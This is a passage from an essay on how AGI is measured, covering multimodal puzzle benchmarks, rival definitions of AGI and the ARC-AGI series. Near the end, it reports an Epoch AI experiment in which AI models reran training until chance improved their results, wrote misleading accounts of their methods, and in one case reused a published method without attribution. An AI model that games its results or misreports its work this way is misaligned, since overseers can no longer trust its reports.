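The way some tests label their tasks makes this problem worse. *PuzzleBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies adding up the numbers in a picture of a grid as logical reasoning. A model that misreads one digit will fail even if it adds correctly.

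A right answer can also be misleading, because the model may have solved a text puzzle rather than a visual one. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a collection of logic puzzles, the boards exist as images, but the models receive them as text. The models' scores therefore don't show whether they could have read the images.

A model that listens to a tune and writes down "low, high, middle" has done the listening itself, much as a musician might, but if the tester supplies that text, the tester has done the listening for it.

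Converting a puzzle into text can also lose information needed to solve it. One puzzle in PuzzleWorld, a collection of puzzle-hunt problems, has four interlocking loops arranged like a clover. The model o3 solved the word clues but lost the layout when it turned the diagram into text, so it got the final answer wrong.

Researchers can use several controls to find out where a model went wrong:

- Supply a transcript of what the model should have seen or heard. A large improvement suggests that it had trouble getting this information from the picture or sound.
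- Test perception alone, for example by asking which of two tones is higher.
- State the rule. A large improvement suggests that the model could perceive the puzzle but not discover how it worked.
- Remove the picture or sound. If the score barely falls, the question gave away too much.
- Give the same content in different forms and compare the answers item by item.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used the last of these controls. They gave models identical information as text, as an image or as a mixture of the two, and the models' answers still varied when the researchers controlled for errors in reading the text in the images. The colour and resolution of the image affected performance, though the font didn't. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) cites similar findings for complex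 documents and for models that also handle sound. So misreading explains only part of the gap, and the form of a question can affect what a model does with information it has read correctly.

### Sound

Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, built an audio test around these controls. It has 201 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires the model to apply a rule to something in a recording. In one group of questions, a car drives past a microphone, and the model has to estimate its speed from the change in the pitch of its engine. Suppose the pitch is 110 vibrations per second as the car approaches and 100 as it drives away. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the Doppler formula gives

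speed = 343 × (110 − 100) / (110 + 100) ≈ 16 metres per second

or about 59 kilometres per hour. Wei and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with different amounts of help. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the model received, besides the question | Score |
|---|---|
| The sound | 29.3% |
| The sound and the rule | 31.3% |
| The sound, the rule and a written note of the relevant observations | 98.5% |
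| The rule but no sound | 23.9% |

In the car example, the note would state the two pitches. The model almost always applied the rule correctly when it had such a note, but did little better than guessing without one. Without notes, it answered 59 of 201 questions correctly, including 10 of the 12 about vowel sounds, and scored 26% on the other 189.

These results are good evidence that the model's difficulty was in getting measurements from the recordings. They don't show that it hears worse than people, because Wei and colleagues haven't yet tested human listeners, and few people could estimate a car's speed this way by ear. The rules come from subjects such as physics and music, so the test doesn't show whether a model could discover an unfamiliar rule in sound. The test can cover only sounds whose relevant features can be described in a sentence, which excludes many questions about timbre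 or several sounds at once.

*SonicBench* isolates perception more directly by asking simple two-choice questions about twelve basic properties of sound, such as pitch and loudness. According to Wei and colleagues, people got 91% right, while most audio models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A small network trained on the output of the models' audio encoders, the parts that first process the sound, got at least 60%, even where the full model was guessing. The encoders' output therefore contained some information that the full models didn't use in their answers. This failure is hard to classify as either perception or reasoning.

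People scored much lower on *RAIL*. On its auditory processing questions, 24 human listeners averaged 64.0%, compared with 51.9% for the model Kimi-Audio and 35.4% for Baichuan-Audio. The gap between people and Kimi-Audio was about 12 points, far smaller than the gap on *SonicBench*. The size of the gap depends on which sounds and questions the testers choose.

Models can do almost as well on some well-known audio benchmarks without the audio. When researchers replaced the recordings with machine-written captions, scores fell by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, compared with more than 30% on STAR-Bench, which its designers built around sounds that are hard to describe in words. A high score on MMAU or MMAR could therefore come mostly from reasoning about text.

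### Pictures

Early in 2025, models were clearly behind people on visual puzzles. *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,168 multiple-choice puzzles that need little specialised knowledge, many of them from China's civil service exam. The median score among 70 volunteers was 75%. The best model, o4-mini, scored 57.0%, just below the 57.5% cutoff for the bottom 5% of people. Later models have probably improved on this, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

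Puzzle hunts are harder because the solver has to work out what to do. *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly puzzle event. In one, the solver has to read lines of musical notes as binary numbers, Morse code and flag signals. o3 identified the Morse code, but then decoded every line as Morse code and got nonsense. EnigmaEval, a similar collection, keeps its puzzles private and separates their text from their images, while PuzzleWorld preserves the original pages because the layout can be part of the puzzle.

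The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. "Structured" puzzles contain things like grids and charts.

| | All | With text | With pictures | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| Novices | 13.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| Enthusiasts | 44.4 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 54.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that pictures make the puzzles harder for models but not for people. The enthusiasts' scores fit this, but the novices' score fell by about a third between the text and picture columns, a slightly larger proportional drop than Gemini's. The nine novices made only 36 attempts in all and solved five, so there is little data behind their scores. The columns also overlap, because most of the puzzles contain text and many mix it with pictures, so comparing them doesn't show how anyone would do on the same puzzle in another form.

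Li and colleagues also give experts a score of 100%, because top teams at Puzzled Pint events consistently finish all five puzzles. Like ARC Prize's two-person rule, this score combines the work of several people.

Newer models do well on a broader mix of puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses riddles, ciphers and logic problems from a website where people set puzzles for one another. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a sample of text puzzles and 64.5% of a sample with pictures. The two samples contain different kinds of puzzle, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the pictures.

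Sharma and colleagues measured that better by also running the picture puzzles without the pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell to 28.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 54.5% to 31.6%. So the models did use the pictures, but they could solve more than a quarter of the puzzles from the words alone. Opus 5.5 did just as well on the geometry puzzles without the diagrams. Someone other than its author had solved nearly every puzzle in the benchmark, but Sharma and colleagues had left out puzzles without an accepted answer, so this doesn't show how often a typical person would succeed.

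Models do far worse when almost all of a puzzle's information is in pictures. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 40 new puzzles, each consisting of one to three line drawings with no explanation of what to do. A model has an hour and can write code to examine the drawings. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 26.7%, and five of the eight models scored below 1%.

Astra solved 80% of the spatial puzzles. The drawings in these puzzles usually show the operation, such as folding a cube, and the model has to carry it out. Astra solved none of the puzzles that required working out a new rule from examples. Across all models and settings, 5 of 870 attempts at those puzzles succeeded, and some of those were lucky guesses based on the theme.

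To find out why, Hong and colleagues told three models the rule for ten of the puzzles. The models' combined score rose from 12.2% to 51.1%. On the rule-discovery puzzles it rose from zero to 85.2%, though only three of the ten were of this kind. A hint about how to represent the puzzle, without the rule, raised the overall score only to 16.7%.

This is almost the reverse of the *AuDiR* result. Gemini's score on the sound questions rose by two points when it was told the rule, because it still couldn't get what it needed from the recordings. Telling the other models the rule raised their scores on the picture puzzles by 39 points, so they could see the drawings well enough to solve many of them once they knew what to look for. Averaging scores across modalities would hide this difference.

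The low scores don't prove that models find it harder to discover rules in pictures than in text. Testing that would require giving models the same puzzles in text, but Hong and colleagues chose clues that are difficult to transcribe. The lack of feedback may contribute to the low scores as much as the pictures do. A player in ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored much higher, can test an idea by making a move, while someone solving a picture cipher can only check an idea against the other clues on the page. Hong and colleagues found that models often settled on a rule that fitted some of the examples without checking it against the rest.

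### Closer to a matched test

*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the same 100 rules into several forms. Each rule turns one string of eight ones and zeros into another. One rule, reversal, turns 10110101 into 10101101. In DNA letters, with G for 1 and A for 0, the same example is GAGGAGAG → GAGAGGAG. In an image, the ones and zeros become pixels of two colours, and in a time series they become upward and downward waves.

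The models saw up to 64 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string. As a control, the researchers shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that a model could still learn what outputs usually looked like but not which output belonged to which input. Accuracy was 9.9 to 31.4 percentage points higher with correct pairings than with shuffled ones in all six main types of data: language, DNA, proteins, number sequences, images and time series. The effect was tiny in music and absent in chess.

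In five of the six forms, correct examples tended to help most with the same rules. The correlations between those five ranged from 0.35 to 0.89. Images were the exception, and their correlations with four of the other forms were only 0.06 to 0.15.

The experiment suggests that learning a rule from examples isn't unique to language. But a separate model was trained on each kind of data, so no single system carried a rule from one kind to another. For example, the protein model's success with reversal doesn't help the language model. Accuracy was also modest, at 26–48% with correct examples.

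*GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model can connect the same pattern in different forms. It uses 25 patterns, including mirror symmetry, recursion and tiling. A picture might show tiling as rows of identical cubbyholes, while a story might repeat the same sentence structure with different characters. In a mirror-symmetry story, the lines before a central line correspond to the lines after it.

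The model saw a picture and had to choose which of four stories had the same pattern. GPT-5.5 got 71.9% right, compared with 82.4% when the options were mathematical statements, which name or define the pattern more explicitly. Models sometimes chose the wrong story even when they had correctly named the pattern in the picture and in every story in separate questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this with the cubbyholes.

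A model that can recognise a pattern in two forms therefore won't necessarily connect them. The matching task is unusual, though, because the pattern is in how the author tells the story rather than in what happens. A person who focused on the plot might make the same mistake.

### Video and drawn answers

None of the results above involve video. The ARC-AGI-3 games unfold over time, but they are turn-based, so a player can treat them as a series of still pictures.

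A video puzzle should depend on the order or speed of events, as the puppet example does. A tester can check this by showing the model a single frame or shuffled frames. If the score doesn't fall, the model didn't need the video. The tester can also give the model a written list of the puppet's actions. A model that can reverse the list but not the clip probably has trouble following the action, while one that fails with both has trouble with the rule.

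The form of the answer matters too, because a model may understand a visual rule but fail to draw the result, as happened on ConceptARC. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) gives image generators examples of a transformation and asks them to draw what it would do to a new picture. A video generator could answer a maze puzzle with a clip of a ball rolling to the exit. The tester would have to check every frame, because the ball might pass through a wall on the way, and a convincing last frame would only show that the model knows what a solved maze looks like.

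### Does general intelligence need every sense?

People don't need every modality to be generally intelligent. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, so she would have scored zero on every picture and sound test in this section. But she learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, earned a university degree and wrote several books.

A system that handles only text could likewise be generally intelligent, so testers should put puzzles into forms that the system can take in, as braille does for blind readers. Lacking a sense is different from failing to apply the same reasoning across the senses a system has. Suppose a model can tell high tones from low ones, remember their order, and reverse a row of letters, but can't work out that a tune follows the same reversal rule. Its reasoning is then more tied to format than a person's usually is.

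ARC-AGI's purpose partly justifies its narrow format. Its designers avoid language to test reasoning with as little learned knowledge as possible. People can attempt the same grid whatever language they speak, and a model gets less help from its training text. Leaving out sound simplifies the test in a similar way, since nobody can fail by mishearing a note.

An ARC-AGI score is weak evidence of how well a system would do in other formats. It can't show whether the system would notice a rule in a conversation, a piece of music or the noise of a faulty engine. The test also depends on perception, since models can do much better or worse on the same grid depending on whether they receive it as a picture or as numbers.

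Success in many formats would be useful evidence of generality, but it isn't enough. A programmer could write one program to convert letters, shapes, tones and puppet movements into lists of symbols, and another to reverse the lists. Together they would pass the matched test in all four forms, but they would fail if the rule changed even slightly, such as to repeating the sequence in its original order. A test therefore needs a wide range of both formats and unfamiliar rules.

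## What does general intelligence include that puzzles leave out?

A test could cover every modality and still consist only of puzzles. A system might then pass it without being able to remember last month's meeting, comfort a friend, or tell whether a project is worth starting. Most rival definitions of AGI are meant to include at least some such abilities.

### What the format excludes

Puzzles make convenient tests because they are short, their rules are fixed, and a computer can check the answers. But those same features exclude a good deal:

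- Memory over months: someone who solves a puzzle can forget it minutes later. A teacher has to remember in May which pupils struggled with fractions in October.
- Ill-defined goals: ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the goal, but every game has one, and the next level appears when they reach it. Nothing like that happens when someone tries to make a town more pleasant to live in.
- Social understanding: the games contain nobody to persuade, reassure or negotiate with.
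- Physical skill: pressing a key takes far less dexterity than cooking a meal or fixing a car.
- Judging which problem matters: the tester has already chosen the puzzle and checked that people can solve it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that people often have to work out what the problem is and whether it has a solution, and to know when to give up.

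Physical skill is the weakest item on this list, since a paralysed person can still be generally intelligent. The others are harder to dismiss because they come up in almost any job and in most of life outside work.

### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. The paper takes its list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, so a system can't get a high score by excelling at only a few.

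The definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. For example, a tester might ask a model to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday, or to say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that they are mouldy. Anyone can try such tasks on a model and estimate its score. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores, in percentage points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
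|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

ARC puzzles belong under on-the-spot reasoning, where finding a hidden rule (induction) is worth 4 points. GPT-5 earned 2 of those points, so solving every such puzzle would have raised its total only from 57% to 59%. ARC-AGI-3 also involves planning and learning rules from feedback, but each of those skills is worth only 1 point.

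Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Developers can partly make up for this by giving a model a long record to reread, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider that a workaround that takes more and more computation and fails over weeks of experience. But people also keep diaries and notes, so a system that kept good records might deserve some credit.

The weights are the definition's main weakness. Speed includes reaction time and how quickly the system can draw circles with a mouse, yet it counts for as much as all on-the-spot reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any memories, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

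A score of 100% also requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The tasks include calculus and judging music, and many graduates would fail some of them. Helen Keller would have lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing. The points for memory are also disputable. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events and needed constant care. But he still scored above average on an IQ test, and few people would say he had lost his general intelligence.

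The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show how much of the gap later models have closed.

### Realistic tasks and human percentiles

Two years earlier, Google DeepMind researchers had proposed a looser framework in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" would reach the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

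Morris and colleagues want the tasks to have ecological validity, meaning they should resemble things people value in real life. This may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. For example, a summary of a patient's medical history is useful, but an expert has to judge whether it is good, whereas a computer can instantly mark an ARC grid that nobody needs solved.

The framework is not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues don't choose the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead.

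Three of the same DeepMind researchers contributed to a more detailed proposal in March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking). It proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and reporting where the system falls in the human range for each faculty.

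Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty has significant weaknesses. Most people also have significant weaknesses by that standard, so a system with none would be more well-rounded than they are. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only 1 in 11.

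Nobody can fill in such a profile yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also think even a complete profile couldn't replace testing a system on the whole job it is meant to do.

### Valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most ...", rather than by a list of mental abilities. Employers and governments care about what AI can do in the economy, and prices give a rough measure of how much people value a task. This standard includes handling long projects, vague instructions and difficult colleagues, to the extent that paid work involves them.

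Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system could be able to do a job but not be legally allowed to. Profit is an even worse measure of intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that could make $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has made billions and isn't generally intelligent.

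The charter's standard also requires much more than one person's intelligence. An excellent surgeon may be a poor plumber, and nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of work. A system could be as generally intelligent as any individual and still fall far short of the standard. The standard also doesn't make clear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages.

OpenAI now gives AGI less prominence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles, published in April, focus more on the present.

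### Criteria for a bet

Forecasting sites need criteria that strangers can apply without arguing, because the sites score people's predictions against them. One question on the site Metaculus asks when an AI system will be able to do all of these:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
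- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The bundle of tests is harder to pass with a single trick, since a chatbot that converses well may be hopeless at the game. The limits on practice also fit Chollet's idea that a system should get less credit the more experience it needed.

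Yet the four parts are an odd sample of what people can do, and none tests memory over months or the choice of a worthwhile problem. Morris and colleagues point out that language models already pass some versions of the Turing test, and that the test often shows how easily people are fooled. About three-quarters of students who take the SAT would fail the mathematics requirement. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would make it fail however good it was at mathematics.

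A stricter Metaculus question added robotics, requiring the system to assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. This requirement covers one of the abilities missing from the first set, but it excludes any system without a suitable body.

### Two critics of ARC

Some researchers doubt that ARC is a general test even of reasoning. In early 2025, after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, Science News quoted Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird."

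Recht is right that the format is peculiar, and the silent games of ARC-AGI-3 are almost as peculiar. But a peculiar instrument can still measure something general, as a mercury thermometer measures temperature. The objection therefore depends on whether ARC scores correlate with success at very different tasks. Recht also doubts that it matters whether a model is generally intelligent, since people can see for themselves whether it is useful.

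José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggested that ARC might only test how well a model recognises images. He said earlier language models could solve similar problems accurately when someone described the grids in text. Image recognition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, even though language models can receive the grids as rows of numbers. But a written description gives a model more help than rows of numbers do, because someone who writes "a red square inside a blue frame" has already picked out the objects, which may be a large part of solving the puzzle.

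Hernández-Orallo's complaint about how companies report results applies to many other benchmarks. Developers often publish a single accuracy figure, so outsiders can't see which kinds of question a model gets wrong.

### A theorem and a score of 7.8%

People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at abstract puzzles too. In July 2026, an AI system did well at mathematics but poorly at puzzles. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol together with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem open since the 1970s. In the same week, ARC Prize listed Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

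The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It excludes graphs in which a single line is the only link between two parts (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). In any other graph, it should be possible to choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. For example, in a graph made of the edges of a triangular pyramid, the loops are the outlines of the four faces, and each edge borders two faces.

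The two results came from different setups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, a configuration called Sol Ultra produced the proof, using 64 subagents that worked in parallel for just under an hour. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning between moves, though that explains only part of Sol's low score.

The tasks were also very different. The conjecture gave Sol an exact goal, and mathematicians had already developed the tools needed to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof short and elementary, and said someone could have found it in the 1980s. Bloom suspects that people tried the natural first idea, saw it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations.

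People also supplied some of the judgement. OpenAI chose the problem and, in its prompt, told the model not to dismiss it as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up. In ARC-AGI-3, Sol had to discover both the rules and the goal. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* cites ARC Prize's finding that Sol almost always worked out a game's basic mechanics but couldn't combine them into a plan when the chain of reasoning got long.

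A person who could prove the conjecture would probably find most of the games manageable, but for AI, one ability is a poor guide to the other. Cognizant's small model shows the opposite pattern on the older puzzles. It solves about three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but can't read a sentence. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation, and take it as evidence that two abilities are at least partly separate. This pair is imperfect because the puzzles differ, and Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

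Sol's low score on the games, 7.8%, is still a reason to deny that it was AGI, since ordinary people could learn to play them. But the score didn't show that Sol was weak at reasoning in general.

### What the model that passed could not do

Systems that score high on puzzles but fail at other things are the more important cases for puzzle tests. GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate because it nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 in September and has also been tested on longer tasks. An October 2026 EconoTimes article gives its score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer.

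| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | | 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Time per OSWorld task | About 75 minutes | About 40 minutes |

Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness, but only 7 points higher on OSWorld. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, and Astra also took about half as long per task. But someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would expect a much larger improvement in computer work than OpenAI found. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's announcement gave no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of paid work in 44 occupations, so the launch results don't settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard.

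Original research requires more judgement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a new method for training AI. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

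After Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and their write-ups were misleading about how well their methods worked. A puzzle game doesn't test honesty or self-criticism, because the game's rules determine whether the player has won.

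However, neither model is known to have mastered ARC-AGI-3. Sol's official score was 7.8%, and ARC Prize lists no score on the games for Fable 5. Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. ARC Prize lists no score for Fable 5.1 either, so Astra is the only one of the four models known to have come close to a perfect score on the games.

Astra did best in the experiment, but the SDPO paper was probably in its training data, and it partly rebuilt that method without attribution. Its result therefore shows little about whether it can invent a method. Astra still fell short of the original result despite its knowledge of SDPO, which shows that it had trouble carrying out a research idea.

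Success at puzzle games evidently doesn't guarantee success at research. But very few people could invent a new training method either, so Astra's failure to do so doesn't show that it lacks the general intelligence of an ordinary person. It would be fairer to compare Astra with a capable person who has no research experience but is given the same paper and enough time to learn the field.

Another study shows more fully what long work involves, though it used earlier models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. Puzzles are also narrow and easy to verify. The study instead gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus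 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use.

The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the people who wrote the original papers rejected the agents' versions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents persisted with unpromising ideas, used less than half of their budgets, and in one case stopped seven hours early. The reviewers may have favoured their own approaches, but the agents' automated reviews had found many of the same problems.

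This study can't show what a model that saturated ARC-AGI-3 would do. Opus 4.8 had scored only about 1.5% on the games, according to Alberto, so it showed the same weakness in unfamiliar situations in both the puzzles and its research.

### Can learning stand in for everything else?

Defenders of puzzle tests can accept that puzzles omit most human skills. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to acquire skills, and wrote in April 2026 that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". By that definition, a list of present skills would measure the wrong thing, because a program might have ten thousand built-in skills and be unable to learn another. A bright sixteen-year-old can't negotiate a contract but could learn to.

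This is a good reply to anyone who only lists things that puzzles don't test. Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new skills essential, because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. But the reply holds only if learning a puzzle game and learning a job depend on largely the same ability.

Learning a game differs from learning a job in how quickly mistakes become apparent. A player sees the effect of a move at once. A manager who hires the wrong person may not realise it for a year, and will never see how the rejected candidate would have done. Puzzles could stand in for such work only if the ability to learn from immediate feedback also let a system learn when feedback is late, ambiguous or missing.

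The system also has to retain what it learns. An apprentice needs to remember a trade for years, much longer than a player needs to remember a game's rules to get through a few more levels. Acquiring a skill therefore includes remembering it for months, so a test that doesn't measure this is incomplete even by ARC Prize's own definition. Social understanding and choosing worthwhile problems are different, because a good learner might pick them up later.

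Researchers could test the defenders' assumption by giving several models and a group of people the same three months of training in an unfamiliar job. The job might be handling complaints for an invented company with its own products, rules and difficult customers. Some models would have high ARC-AGI-3 scores and others low ones, but all would begin about equally good at the job.

If the games measure a general ability to learn, models that score high on them should also improve faster at a job than low-scoring models, and keep their lead when the company changes its rules. If they improve no faster, or have to relearn the job each week, then learning games quickly is not enough for general intelligence.

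## Can a test define AGI if it is replaced whenever machines pass it?

ARC Prize has responded to high scores by making harder tests. It announced ARC-AGI-2 three months after o3 did well on the first version, launched ARC-AGI-3 a year later, and plans a fourth version for early 2027. A company whose models keep passing might accuse the foundation of changing the standard after someone has met it.

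The accusation is fair only if ARC Prize promised something different beforehand. Chollet and the foundation have made claims about both fluid intelligence and AGI, and their claims about AGI have been more consistent.

### What the makers promised

In 2019, Chollet suggested that if a system could solve the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as well as people do, it could learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-level fluid intelligence. Chollet called this highly speculative and admitted that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted success at anything else. The test's name did not yet include "AGI".

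In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a language model that scored 80% within a year would put the field on track to AGI. Chollet doubted that this would happen and said that, if it did, he would want to know how the model had done it. He would be more persuaded by many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it, which he would consider "on the path to AGI".

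Six months later, o3 scored above 80% when given enough computation. Chollet accepted that it could adapt to new tasks, but wrote in ARC Prize's announcement that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI", and that the foundation had said so dozens of times that year. Plans to replace the benchmark predated o3's result. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun in 2022, and earlier that December ARC Prize had said that many of the original tasks gave little useful information about general intelligence and that it intended to launch a new version in 2025.

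The claim about fluid intelligence did change. In January 2025, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible", in a post reproduced in Willison's *10 posts tagged “francois-chollet”*. Chollet added that passing it shows a system has some fluid intelligence but reveals little about how close the system is to a human. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim. Chollet had a good reason to revise it, since brute-force search had solved many of the puzzles, and Chollet had warned in the 2019 paper that such shortcuts might exist. But someone who took the original claim seriously could reasonably think the standard had changed.

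Some outsiders also said in advance that passing the later versions would not be enough for AGI. After the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI considered harmful* replied that human-level scores on ARC-AGI-2 or the unfinished ARC-AGI-3 would be necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

The publicity for ARC-AGI-3 made a bolder claim. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, ARC Prize said the test would signal AGI's arrival. Less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize then pointed out that it had said at launch that saturating the test wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI".

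The two statements are compatible, since passing a test can be a sign of AGI without proving it. But if a machine passes and the test's maker says it is not AGI, people may wonder what the test was for. The foundation also admits that it wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people to solve a game, when Astra needed fewer.

### The residual gap

ARC Prize responds to the criticism that it keeps changing the standard by saying it never intended passing any single version to count as reaching AGI. The series measures what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. When AI systems close one part of the gap, the designers look for another. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-2 targets "what is feasible for humans but still out of reach for AI".

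This policy makes low scores at launch hard to interpret. Suppose a teacher writes each year's exam using only the kinds of question that one pupil got wrong the year before. The pupil will start badly every year, however much they have learned. Their low mark shows there are still things they can't do, but not how many. In the same way, the best models' score of 0.26% when ARC-AGI-3 came out showed that the designers had found something people could do and the models couldn't, not that the models had 0.26% of human intelligence.

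Finding such gaps can be useful even if none of the tests defines AGI. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) summarises an interview in which Mike Knoop argued that the series reveals missing abilities before they matter commercially. In Knoop's account, AI systems could not beat the first version until reasoning models arrived, and they beat the second when models became good at programming as agents. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and Knoop was explaining them after the fact.

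Replacing the test also lets researchers see whether a skill carries over from one version to the next. Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The following April, the released model scored about 3% at its medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, though it was not the version of o3 that had done so well on the first test. Average human scores on the first two versions were about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's score later dropped similarly from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3.

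Scores drop with each new version partly because the designers look for tasks that current models fail. Even so, a system that could learn as well as a person should do well on a new version immediately, without months of work by its developers. Scores on the first day of ARC-AGI-4 will therefore be more informative than scores a year later, especially for models that finished training before the test's format became public.

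### When nobody can write another test

Chollet has proposed a way for the series to end. By December 20, 2024, when ARC Prize announced the o3 result, he had written that people will know AGI has arrived when it is "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

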